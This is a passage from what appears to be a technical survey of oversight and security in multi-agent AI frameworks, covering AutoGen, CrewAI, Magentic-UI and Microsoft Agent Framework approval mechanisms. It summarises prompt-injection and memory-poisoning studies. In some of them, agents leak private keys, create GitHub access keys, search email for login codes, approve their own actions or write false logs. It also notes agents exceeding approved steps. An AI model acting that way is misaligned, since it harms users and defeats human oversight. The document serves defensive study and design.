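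In the long-term memory test, all four systems shared one search index, which returned poisoned notes 82.3% of the time. The final answers repeated the false claims in 45.1% to 49.3% of cases. AutoGen's rate had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points across three repetitions, so these results don't support ranking the four systems. Accuracy without poisoning was only 24.1% to 33.3%, so the test poorly represents a system that someone would use.

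The choice of model can matter much more. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on OpenClaw with malicious rules or false facts already in memory. The share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 38.5%. These outcomes were harmful actions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Lazer and colleagues. But they show that a rate measured with GPT-4o-mini is a poor guide to the same framework's rate with a different model.

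If a system stores approvals as text in the agent's memory, an attacker who poisons that memory could forge one, such as a false note that the user has already agreed to all future payments. Approvals should be kept in a separate record that the model can't write to.

### Is AutoGen safer than CrewAI?

*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* reached a more definite conclusion than Lazer and colleagues. The researchers built a seven-agent imitation of a university's student information system, once in AutoGen and once in CrewAI. They ran 13 attacks on each version with each of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Nova Pro. AutoGen's agents refused 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%) and CrewAI's refused 20 (30.8%).

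The study attributes this to AutoGen's design. In its AutoGen version, an agent must call a function to hand over a request, which gives the model another chance to refuse. The next agent receives the whole conversation and might recognise an attack that a summary would hide. Agents can also hand over directly to each other, so an attacker may have to convince several of them. In the CrewAI version, a central orchestrator assigns all the tasks, often in its own words, and the other agents tend to trust it.

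This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing only one of these features. Shared history also exposes every agent to any hostile text it contains. Lazer and colleagues' AutoGen system was the most likely of the four to repeat a false claim from its conversation.

Based on the published results, little of the gap can safely be attributed to the frameworks. CrewAI did worse in all 14 combinations of model and attack where the two versions differed, which is unlikely to be chance. But only two of the 13 attacks had the same wording on both frameworks, and 12 of the 14 differences involve attacks with different wording. In one of these, the researchers asked CrewAI's orchestrator to list its fellow agents but asked AutoGen's to list and explain its transfer functions, and a model could reasonably answer one request and refuse the other.

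On the two attacks worded the same in both frameworks, AutoGen refused five of ten attempts and CrewAI refused three. AutoGen's two extra refusals both came from Nova Pro. One of these "attacks" was a plain request for a student's details, which the paper describes as a baseline test of access to legitimate data. Across all 13 attacks, Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for ten of the 14 differences in refusals between the frameworks. With the other three models, AutoGen refused 18 of 39 attempts and CrewAI refused 14.

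The scoring makes the rates harder to interpret. An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to carry it out, even when an outside safeguard blocked it. By that rule, LangChain's interrupted deletion would be a successful attack, although Lazer and colleagues count it as protected. The results table also lists a success for the attacker when Grok 2 on CrewAI made up a secret after an attack told it to search for one.

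Confusion, however, counted as a refusal. Nova Pro in particular sometimes got stuck in loops or passed a request between agents without making progress. Only the AutoGen version let specialist agents pass requests directly to each other, so some of its refusals may have been malfunctions. The researchers confirmed that ordinary questions about grades and account balances worked, but didn't run a harmless version of each attack.

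*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* also extends earlier work by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which had used the same instructions, models and tools in AutoGen and CrewAI. According to the paper, Unit 42 found that most of the risks came from vague instructions, excessive access, flaws in the tools and poorly isolated code, and didn't depend on the framework.

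### Separating the framework from the model

Neither comparison isolates the framework's effect. Lazer and colleagues used one model, so their results might change with another. They also had to write different code for each framework, and the protected versions included checks that a developer would have to add. For these reasons, they decline to call any framework intrinsically safer. The penetration test used five models, but its attacks differed between frameworks.

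In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) also used the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in all eight agent designs they tested. On average, attacks caused a security failure in 29% of runs with LangGraph, 48% with CrewAI and 51% with AutoGPT. They didn't test AutoGen, and they too decline to rank the products. Their preprint still contains placeholder notes, so the figures need confirmation. LangGraph's good result contrasts with its 92.6% in the conversation test by Lazer and colleagues, which suggests that how a framework compares with others depends on which attacks the researchers choose.

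A framework's effect on scores can depend on the model. Li and colleagues tested eight models on OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw, using the same tasks and the same model as judge. The frameworks' average scores were almost equal, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3 out of 100 respectively. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on OpenClaw and 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 on OpenClaw and 71.7 on Hermes.

Hermes has stricter rules for tool permissions, which caused some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempts to fail early and left more runs incomplete. In most of the tests, the score also depends on recognising the attack and finishing the user's task, so strict permissions can lower it even if they prevent harm. The model's lower score with Hermes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Hermes was less secure.

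Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, dealt with this problem directly in tests of agents that use websites. A *harness* is the software around a model that turns its replies into actions, including the framework and its settings. The researchers paired every attack with a harmless task that needed the same clicks or typing. If an agent failed both, they treated the result as inability and left it out. With $D$ for attacks that the agent resisted although it could do the harmless version, and $A$ for attacks that succeeded, the defence rate is

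$$\frac{D}{D+A}.$$

Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed and 70 fail, but the agent also fails the harmless version of 40 of those 70. A simple count gives a defence rate of 70%. The corrected rate excludes those 40 cases and is $30/(30+30)$, or 50%.

Six harnesses and seven models took part. The defence rates for two of the models show how much the results depended on the combination:

| Model | Agent-E | Skyvern 1.0 | Skyvern 2.0 |
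|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 62% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 92% | 78% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was much safer than GPT-4o in both versions of Skyvern but less safe in Agent-E. A statistical analysis found that the harness, the model and their combination all had strong effects on safety. Results also need to specify the harness version, because the average defence rate across all seven models fell from 78% in Skyvern 1.0 to 58% in Skyvern 2.0. Skyvern 2.0 completed more tasks than any other harness, and a system that is better at completing tasks can also be better at completing the ones an attacker gives it.

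These are web agents, so the percentages don't carry over to AutoGen. The same method would work for comparing AutoGen and CrewAI, but nobody has yet published such a comparison. The settings may matter more than the framework. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI results in which a model's measured tendency to attack systems outside its task fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the production harness and instructions instead of a research set-up. OpenAI reported this figure itself, for a single evaluation. To find out whether a system is safe, a developer should test it with the exact model, framework and settings it will run with, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

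## Magentic-UI (2025): asking before actions that cannot be undone

An authorisation check can enforce a user's limits only if the system has been given them. Users rarely spell them out in advance, so the system often has to ask. Microsoft built Magentic-UI, a version of Magentic-One, to study when and how an agent should ask. It keeps the orchestrator and the workers for browsing, files and code, and treats the user as another team member to whom the orchestrator can assign steps. Microsoft Research introduced it as a research prototype on 19 May 2025 in *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*.

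### Where a person can step in

*Magentic-UI*, the paper on the system, gives the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. If the request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then shows a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of a worker. The employee can edit the plan, for instance to use the right booking site, and the agents start on it only after the employee accepts it. (The orchestrator can search the web while drafting the plan, so untrusted text can reach it before anyone has approved anything.)

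During the run, the employee can watch the browser, pause the agents and take over the mouse to pick a different seat. The agents can also hand the browser to the employee to enter payment details or solve a captcha. They need approval before making the booking. Afterwards, the employee can check the result against a log and screenshots, or ask follow-up questions. The paper calls the planning stage *co-planning* and the shared work during the run *co-tasking*.

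| Form of involvement | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | A misunderstood request, or a poor method such as searching the wrong shop | Problems that appear only during the run |
| Interrupting or taking over | A visible wrong turn, such as the wrong date in a form | A wrong turn while the user is doing something else |
| Answering questions | Missing information, such as which substitute to buy for a sold-out product | A gap that the agents fill with a guess |
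| Approving an action | A purchase, email or upload that the user doesn't want | A harmful action that triggers no prompt, or looks harmless in the prompt |
| Checking the result | A wrong or incomplete answer | Nothing on the screen may reveal a side effect, and the check comes too late to prevent one |

Magentic-UI's most important change is that it asks the user to approve a revised plan, whereas Magentic-One revised failing plans by itself. The user can therefore step in after the obvious options have failed and before the agents try something as unusual as Magentic-One's attempts to email strangers.

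Approving a plan still doesn't determine exactly what the agents will do. A worker can take several actions within one step and change its approach without returning to the orchestrator, and the researchers often saw agents do more than a step described. For example, a user who approves the step "find the latest papers" hasn't approved each click an agent makes to carry it out.

The researchers instructed Magentic-UI's orchestrator to do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. They arrived at this wording through informal use, because they had no data on when to interrupt users.

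### How the action guard works

Magentic-UI checks individual actions with a component called the *action guard*:

1. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is "always", clicking a button is "maybe" and scrolling is "never".
2. Before a worker acts, the guard looks up the mark.
3. If the mark is "never", the action goes ahead.
4. If it is "always", the user has to approve or refuse the action.
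5. If it is "maybe", a language model receives a description of the action and the history of the run, and answers YES or NO to whether a person should approve it. After a YES, the user gets an approval prompt. After a NO, the action goes ahead.

Ordinary code handles the "always" and "never" branches, so a hostile web page can't stop the guard from requesting approval before an upload. But buying, sending and deleting on the web usually happen through a click, so the model makes many of the important decisions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) criticizes agents for treating a "Confirm Delete" button just like a "Next" button. Code that checks only whether the action is a click can't distinguish them either.

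The model's instructions require approval for actions that could be hard to undo, and also for those that could affect safety, involve private data or important system settings, or affect other people. They make approval the default when the model is unsure. Some of the examples conflict. Code that creates files the user hasn't approved needs approval, but the instructions also list "creating or opening files" among the actions that don't, so the examples don't settle whether creating a new spreadsheet needs approval.

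The history helps the model judge an action in context, but it also contains text from web pages. A page could include text written to make the model conclude that the user has already agreed to a purchase.

**An invented example.** Suppose a run has 40 actions: 25 marked "never", 12 "maybe" and 3 "always". The model flags 4 of the 12 "maybe" actions, so the user sees $3+4=7$ prompts instead of 40. Now suppose that 2 of the 12 really need review, and that the model misses each with probability 0.1, independently. The chance that at least one passes without review is

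$$1-(1-0.1)^2 = 0.19,$$

or 19%. Over ten such runs it is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. To bring the figure for a single run down to 1%, the model could miss only about one in 200 of the actions that need review. The calculation also assumes that the developer marked every action correctly, because nobody reviews the 25 "never" actions.

The guard may also miss the same problems that the agents miss. NewReleases' *github microsoft/magentic-ui v0.1.6* reproduces a sample configuration in which the action guard uses the same model as all the agents.

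*SEAM* (2026) rebuilt runs of computer-use agents up to the page before a final confirmation, then asked the agent whether to submit or stop. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and harmless work by less than 3 points. When the fact that made the action harmful was on the page, harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the fact several steps earlier, in the email with the request, the question had almost no effect. A separate reviewer might do better, but it would need the relevant fact pointed out to it, rather than left in a long history.

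### Reversibility depends on context

Reversibility is a useful test because a developer can apply it before knowing the user or the task. But the same action can be easy to undo in one situation and impossible in another. Clicking the same button to cancel a flight might cost nothing with a flexible ticket and several hundred dollars with a cheap one.

The order of actions matters too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes frontier models that were asked to rebook a flight, cancelled the original, and then found no suitable alternative, leaving the traveller without a flight. A prompt before the cancellation would have helped only if it had shown that the agent hadn't yet found a replacement. A developer could prevent this more reliably by blocking the cancellation tool until the system has a replacement on hold.

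Whether a person can undo an action also depends on the surrounding software. Websites and desktop programs often have an undo button or a confirmation window. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* notes that a destructive terminal command takes effect at once, with neither. The mark for "run a program" therefore can't be right for every program, and a container or a backup does more than a better mark would to make these actions reversible.

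Checking only whether an action can be undone also misses harm that builds up over many small steps, such as Magentic-One's repeated logins, and it can lead the agent to ask about actions the user plainly wanted. Someone who asks an agent to send an email has already authorised an irreversible action, so asking again is useful mainly if the recipient or the text might be wrong.

### Benchmark scores without a user

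The researchers first tested Magentic-UI without a user and approved all plans and actions automatically, so these scores measure the agents without their safeguards. They ran the tests in April and May 2025. The scores below are for versions using OpenAI's o4-mini, except on WebGames, where the browser and file agents used GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Magentic-UI | Best other system listed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
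| GAIA | 42.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench (accuracy) | 27.6% | 28.3% | – |
| WebVoyager, tasks on 15 live websites | 82.2% | 89.1% | – |
| WebGames, 53 interactive puzzles | 45.5% | 43.1% | 95.7% |

The comparisons are rough because the systems used different models and studies score WebVoyager in different ways. Later models have scored higher. The running times may be more useful to someone supervising an agent. On WebVoyager, the median successful run took just under two minutes and the median failed run almost four, so an unusually long run is worth checking.

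### A language model in the role of the user

To measure what a user's help could add, the researchers had a language model play the user on 162 GAIA questions. The simulated user commented on the plan, answered requests for help, and supplied a final answer if the agents gave none. The agents used GPT-4o throughout.

| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
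|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The notes came from solution plans that people had written for GAIA. The researchers adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it from giving away answers, but it still gave them away in 6% of the tasks in which Magentic-UI produced a final answer.

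Requests for help were rare and can't explain most of the gain. With the notes, the agents asked for help in about 16 tasks, but the team solved about 35 more. The rest of the gain must have come from comments on the plan or from answers that the simulated user supplied in 18% of tasks (about 29), so some of the improvement may have come from the simulated user doing the task itself.

The paper calls these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. That holds for a well-informed person who is paying attention, but a real user may be in a meeting when the question arrives, may misread it, and won't usually have a written solution. The experiment didn't measure anyone's time, so it can't support the paper's claim that such help takes a fraction of the time needed to do the work by hand.

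The test with a simulated user also doesn't measure safety, because that user never had to decide whether to allow a payment or a deletion. The simulated user was a language model that read every message in full, so the test can't show how often a person would approve something without reading it.

### Twelve people and three tasks at once

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. All worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

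Magentic-UI scored 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, although only five participants agreed that they would like to use it often. Participants liked editing the plan, mostly to add their own preferences. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought that adding food to a cart was too minor to need approval. Two would have accepted more approval prompts than strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting a change.

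Four participants wanted to be able to suggest an alternative as well as approve or refuse. A refusal rules out only one action, so the agents have to guess what would be acceptable. Refusals do seem to prevent the refused action with current models. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gave three models 100 simulated retail decisions each, once with approval and once with refusal. No refused action took effect, and each model completed 96 to 100 of the approved ones. With 100 trials per model, the refusal result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

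Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, counted the errors that remained after participants and agents had worked together. Among runs that did not hit technical problems or run out of time, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agents couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The action guard couldn't have caught these errors, because neither estimating a price nor writing a false log entry is an irreversible action. Yet a family could then buy passes based on the estimate, and the prompt before the payment wouldn't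 show where the figure came from.

Some participants noticed a problem but didn't act on it. One saw that the agents weren't using the aquarium's official website but was "just gonna trust it". The same person felt comfortable leaving tasks in the background because the system appeared to have many safeguards.

Even with better summaries, people missed many wrong answers. In a second study, 12 people judged finished runs using three experimental displays. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agents' steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agents' assumptions. Each display was used for different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agents' process looked reasonable.

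Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with another group of 12. Participants found errors faster, but overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agents were right. These studies are small and their participants work in technology, but they still weigh against relying on a final check to catch errors that get past the plan and the action guard.

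### What the approval prompt shows

An approval prompt can appear at the right moment but omit what the user needs to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Sending is irreversible, so a guard like Magentic-UI's should ask the user. But the recipient is right, the file name is ordinary and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

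Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
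| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last display shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it. The user's original restriction appears next to this, and the user decides whether the agent may proceed.

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of arranging it is less certain. The estimated difference between the last two displays was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either display. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept people alert. Someone who sees hundreds of harmless prompts for every dangerous one may soon stop reading them.

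The consequence display relies on software that records which files the agent made from which others. Hossain and colleagues also let this software block actions by itself, without taking up anyone's time. With one small open model as the agent, attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. However, the software needs a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, it found 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, instead of 86%.

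Magentic-UI's guard has no comparable record of where a file's contents came from. Its model would have to infer the source from the history, which the SEAM result suggests is difficult.

### Twenty-four attacks and a sandbox

The Magentic-UI researchers tested security with 24 scenarios of their own. They included direct requests to read private files, phishing pages, and text files and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded against the default settings. Sorting the outcomes in the paper by what stopped each attack gives the following counts:

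| What stopped the attack | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator made a new plan and waited for the user to approve it | 15 |
| The agents ignored the instruction or left the site | 4 |
| The agents asked permission, and the file would have been missing from the sandbox anyway | 3 |
| The agents printed the system's settings, but the sandbox held no secret keys | 1 |
| The system blocked the address | 1 |

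In most scenarios the protection came from requiring approval of a new plan, which works only if the orchestrator detects something unexpected. Like LangChain's interrupted deletion, these 15 runs don't show whether a person would have refused approval.

If a user did approve, other limits would remain. The agents' browser and programs run in Docker containers. The browser starts without the user's saved logins, though a user who logs in to Google for one task may expose that account in the next. The user can also set an *allow-list* of websites. The agents need approval to visit any other site, and the prompt shows the address, the page title and the reason for the visit. The user can check the address, but the reason presumably comes from a model, which may be repeating an attacker's explanation.

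The researchers then switched off the protections in a development version that used GPT-4o. The phishing attempts still failed, but the researchers varied the hidden instructions and got the agents to send out private keys, create a lasting access key for a GitHub account and search the user's email for one-time login codes. They also got an agent to log in to Magentic-UI's web page and approve its own actions. That attack failed under the default settings only because the system blocked the page's address. Any approval page that an agent can open needs a similar block, or a separate login that the agent doesn't have.

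Because the researchers removed several protections together, the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributes. They also describe refining their attacks only against the unprotected version, so the 24 failed attacks may overstate how well the default settings would resist a persistent attacker.

### Later versions: a model trained to stop

Microsoft has replaced Magentic-UI with MagenticLite, which runs on small models that fit on a user's own hardware. *Magentic-UI*, a copy of the project's repository page, dates version 0.2.1 to 21 May 2026. The older version, which is for larger models, is still available on a separate branch, according to Microsoft's *MagenticLite*.

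The new system, MagenticLite, still stops for approval, but the browser model is now trained to stop at *critical points*. *Fara-1.5* (2026), the paper on the current browser model, defines these as moments when the task is ambiguous, needs information the user hasn't given, or requires an irreversible action the user hasn't authorised. The last condition improves on a test of reversibility alone, because a user who has clearly asked for a booking doesn't have to authorise it twice.

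The earlier model was more cautious. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes 23 tasks that tested whether the model would stop in time. In a hotel booking it stopped as soon as a form requested personal details, and in a restaurant reservation it filled in the date and time but didn't click "Reserve". Stopping at every such form made the model less useful. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* reports that the team recalibrated the critical points after real use, so that they no longer block tasks such as filling in forms. But filling in a form can also send personal details to the wrong website, so each time developers relax a critical point, they need to test for dangerous actions that now pass without a prompt, as well as count the interruptions saved.

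MagenticLite also plans one step at a time, which makes it easier to change course. But the user probably has less to check at the start than with Magentic-UI's full plan, so oversight depends more on the stops during the run.

A virtual machine now isolates the browser and the programs from the rest of the user's computer. Software around the models detects critical actions in code, while the browser model detects forms, payments and logins. Replacing the browser model could therefore remove the requests for approval before payments.

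## Microsoft Agent Framework (2025–2026): what the successor to AutoGen automates and what it asks about

In Microsoft Agent Framework, the general-purpose library that replaced AutoGen, the developer marks the functions that need a person's approval, and ordinary code holds every call to them. These stops don't depend on the model, whereas MagenticLite relies partly on a trained model to detect when it should stop. However, they cover only the marked functions, and the surrounding application has to find the right person and store the request until that person answers.

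### The merger and AutoGen's support status

Until 2025, Microsoft developed two agent libraries. AutoGen came from its research division and was used mainly to experiment with teams of agents. Semantic Kernel was a more conservative toolkit with content moderation, telemetry (automatic records of what a program does) and connectors to company software. Microsoft Agent Framework combines AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel's connectors and monitoring because developers had asked for both in one product.

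*Introducing Microsoft Agent Framework (Preview)* (Quintanilla, 2025) announced the preview on 1 October 2025. Microsoft published a release candidate with all the features planned for version 1.0 on 19 February 2026 (Microsoft, 2026) and released version 1.0 on 3 April. Microsoft then described the multi-agent patterns as stable, but the Python package that contains them did not reach 1.0 until 8 July, according to *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (Microsoft, 2026).

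Moving a program from AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework can change how much it does without human input. The replacement for AutoGen's `AssistantAgent` keeps calling tools by default until it has a result. Several examples on AutoGen's project page set a limit of ten rounds of tool calls, so a developer who ports such an agent should check that a limit still applies.

Microsoft's commitment to AutoGen has weakened since the preview. In October 2025, Zhu promised in *AutoGen Update*, on behalf of the maintainers, that the library would keep receiving critical bug fixes and security patches. VentureBeat quoted a similar promise from Microsoft for both older libraries. Since the successor reached version 1.0, AutoGen's project page has described it as community managed. The project still accepts security patches, but the page contains no commitment from Microsoft to write them. A company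 that still uses AutoGen to run model-written code should decide who would fix a newly discovered vulnerability.

### Reconciling invoices with an agent or a workflow

In Agent Framework, a developer can let an agent choose its own next step or define the process in a *workflow*, a graph written in code. The graph's nodes, called executors, do the work, and its edges determine where each result goes next. An executor can contain an agent, so a fixed process can still use a model for a step that needs judgement. Microsoft expects most production systems to combine agents and workflows.

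Microsoft recommends an agent for open-ended tasks and a workflow for processes with well-defined steps. It also advises developers to write an ordinary function instead if one can handle the task.

Suppose a company wants to compare 40 supplier invoices with its orders and email any supplier whose invoice doesn't match. An agent would get the request and tools for reading invoices, looking up orders and sending email, and would decide the sequence of steps. In a workflow, one executor loads the invoices, and another compares the amounts using a rule in code. Matching invoices go to an archive. For each mismatch, an agent drafts an email, a person reviews it, and a final executor sends it.

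| Step | How the agent could fail | How the workflow could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | It stops after 35 and reports that it has finished | It skips a file format that the developer didn't expect |
| Compare them with the orders | It accepts a wrong amount because a note on the invoice explains it away | It treats every partial delivery as a billing error |
| Choose the recipients | It uses an address printed on a forged invoice | It uses an outdated address from the supplier list |
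| Send the emails | It sends some before it has checked all the invoices, or sends one twice | It sends dozens of wrong complaints because of one bad rule |

The workflow's mistakes are easier to find in advance than the agent's. A developer can run the comparison rule on last month's invoices and see that it flags every partial delivery. The developer would learn less from running the same test on the agent, which may take different steps next month. A hostile note in an invoice also couldn't make the workflow skip the review.

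For this task, the workflow is the better choice, with an agent only for steps where the input varies, such as drafting the emails or reading an unusual invoice. The agent would be more useful if the company didn't yet know why its accounts didn't match and wanted to find out.

A workflow can still let a model decide whether a person sees a case. Microsoft describes a fraud-detection workflow that sends each alert to several specialised agents and pauses for an analyst when the assessed risk is high. The code fixes where the review happens, but alerts assessed as low-risk skip it. If the agents make those assessments, an alert they misread as harmless never reaches the analyst. For the invoices, the developer could avoid this by requiring review of every email, or of every disputed amount above a set sum.

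### The Magentic orchestration

Agent Framework also includes Magentic orchestration, a version of Magentic-One's design. Microsoft calls the orchestrator a manager and the workers specialists. The prompts come from Magentic-One, released in 2024, but developers supply their own specialists. Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well the orchestration works outside the original design.

The developer chooses the specialists and can limit the number of rounds, consecutive stalled rounds and restarts by the manager. According to Microsoft, "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." Microsoft's sample allows ten rounds, three consecutive stalls and two restarts. Limiting rounds doesn't limit the number of emails sent, because a specialist can call a tool several times before reporting back to the manager.

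With review switched on, a person can review the plan before the specialists start. The review request contains the plan and a flag that shows whether a stall triggered the review. After a stall, it also includes the progress ledger. The person can approve the plan or send comments, which make the manager write another. The person also sees revised plans, as in Magentic-UI.

The review is on by default in .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, but off by default in Python. A team that rewrites a .NET program in Python loses the review unless it turns this option on.

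In both of Microsoft's samples, pressing Enter approves the plan, which repeats a weakness of AutoGen's prompts. The .NET sample also approves the plan if it runs as a background job with no keyboard input, because it treats the missing input as an empty reply. The equivalent Python command for reading input would raise an error instead. These are teaching samples, but a developer who reuses the .NET version in a nightly job would have a review step that approves every plan.

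The training page *Use Magentic orchestration* advises against the pattern when the path to a solution is fixed, or when developers expect frequent stalls with no clear way to resolve them. This advice rules out the pattern for most of the invoice task.

### What the person approves, and how the run waits

Approving a plan that includes "email the suppliers" doesn't show the person any of the emails. For that, the developer has to mark the function that sends them. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes the procedure:

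1. The developer marks the function, in Python with `approval_mode="always_require"` and in .NET by wrapping it in `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction`.
2. When the model requests the function, the framework doesn't execute it. The run ends with an approval request in place of a final answer.
3. The application takes the function's name and arguments from the request and shows them to a person.
4. The application starts a new run that contains the person's decision, as true or false.
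5. The framework carries out or denies the call, and the agent continues. The application repeats the procedure until no requests remain.

This design fails safely if the developer forgets to handle the requests, because the emails stay unsent. In AutoGen, a person who skipped the prompt let the program run.

How much the approval prompt shows depends on the application. Microsoft's Python sample prints the function's name and arguments, which for an email would include the recipient and the text. The .NET sample prints only the name. Someone who saw only `SendEmail` would have to decide whether to approve it without knowing the recipient or the text. Even the full arguments wouldn't show whether the disputed amount was right.

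As in Magentic-UI, the only documented answers are yes and no, so a person who wants to correct one figure in an email has to reject the whole email and give the agent a new instruction.

Two details in the Python samples would matter if a developer replaced their weather function with one that sends email. One sample sets the person's answer to `True`, with a comment marking it as a placeholder for real input, so the program approves every request until a developer changes it. The loop that handles several requests starts each new run with the original task and the latest decision, but without the results of earlier rounds. An agent that has already emailed one supplier may therefore have no record of it when it requests approval to email the next, and could propose the first email again. Keeping the conversation in a session should avoid this, because the agent can then see what it has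 already done.

Microsoft's examples also imply that an unmarked function runs without approval. A comment in the complete sample recommends `always_require` in production, even though the function only looks up the weather. Following that advice literally would bring back the indiscriminate prompts of AutoGen's `ALWAYS` mode. Marking only functions that send, pay, delete or publish would produce fewer prompts, but, as with AG2's approval hook, an agent could still take the same actions another way without approval, such as by sending email from a command line.

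Some checks don't need a person. Agent Framework has *middleware*, code that can intercept an agent's behaviour at each stage of a run. A developer could use it to reject any email to an address outside the supplier list before anyone sees an approval prompt. The person would then only have to judge whether the complaint is justified.

### An approval that arrives days later

Because each request ends a run, nobody has to answer immediately. An application can queue the request, so a manager can approve Monday's emails on Friday. A workflow can also save a *checkpoint*, a record of its state that lets it continue after an interruption. In Microsoft's .NET sample for plan review, the program saves a checkpoint after each completed step, receives the person's answer, then resumes from the last checkpoint and passes the answer on.

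That sample keeps its checkpoints in memory, so they disappear if the program closes. An application that has to wait over a weekend needs permanent storage. *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026) lists workflow checkpointing, resumption and "improved approval continuity" among recent additions for Python programs with a web interface. These additions make it easier to leave a run waiting, but they don't check whether the approved action still makes sense.

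An approval can arrive after the facts have changed, and Microsoft's tutorial on tool approval sets no expiry time for a request. Suppose an agent asks on Monday to send a supplier a complaint about a 300-euro overcharge. The supplier issues a corrected invoice on Wednesday, and the manager approves the complaint on Friday. The request is genuine and the manager has authority to approve it, but the complaint is now wrong. The application can reject answers that arrive more than, say, 24 hours after the request, and check the invoice again just before sending the complaint.

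Resuming can also repeat an action. If the mail server accepts the email and the program crashes before saving its next checkpoint, resuming from the previous one may send the email again under the same approval. Each email should therefore have a unique number that the mail function records and refuses to use twice. The function should also check that the email still matches the text the manager approved.

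The Python sample for plan review links each answer to the request's identifier, which should keep an answer to one plan from approving another. This link doesn't establish who gave the answer.

### Approving through a chat channel

On 26 August 2026, *Introducing agent and workflow channels* (van Valkenburg, 2026) presented Python packages that connect an agent to outside channels. There are packages for Telegram, a messaging service; A2A, a protocol through which agents contact each other; and MCP, a protocol that lets an agent discover and call outside tools. Another package accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's Responses interface.

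These packages translate messages between the channel and the agent. The developer's application must still handle routing, storage, authentication (verifying who someone is) and authorisation, and decide which conversation each message belongs to. If it recognises the same person in Telegram and in a web application, that person can start a task in one and continue it in the other. The function that makes this connection in van Valkenburg's example is only an illustration, and developers have to write their own.

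The channel package therefore doesn't define who may approve an action. Suppose the company connects its invoice agent to a Telegram group with a clerk, a manager and an outside accountant. If the application accepts any "yes" from the group, any of the three can approve a complaint email to a supplier. The application should instead check the sender's verified account against a list of people who may approve that kind of email. It also needs a rule for conflicting answers, such as when the manager refuses on Telegram while the clerk approves in the web application.

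Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI* describes how a server sends an approval request to the user's browser as a tool call. The browser returns the decision as the tool's result, and the server converts it into the form the agent expects. A correctly formatted message doesn't prove that the right person clicked the button, so the server should verify the user separately.

With A2A and MCP, the requester may be another agent. A purchasing agent could call the invoice agent as a tool, and an approval prompt might then go back to the purchasing agent. Unless the application forwards the prompt to a person, one model could approve another's actions, and the approval step would still look intact in the log.

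### More work between one person's decision and the next

Several other features let agents do more without supervision, even though they don't remove any approval step.

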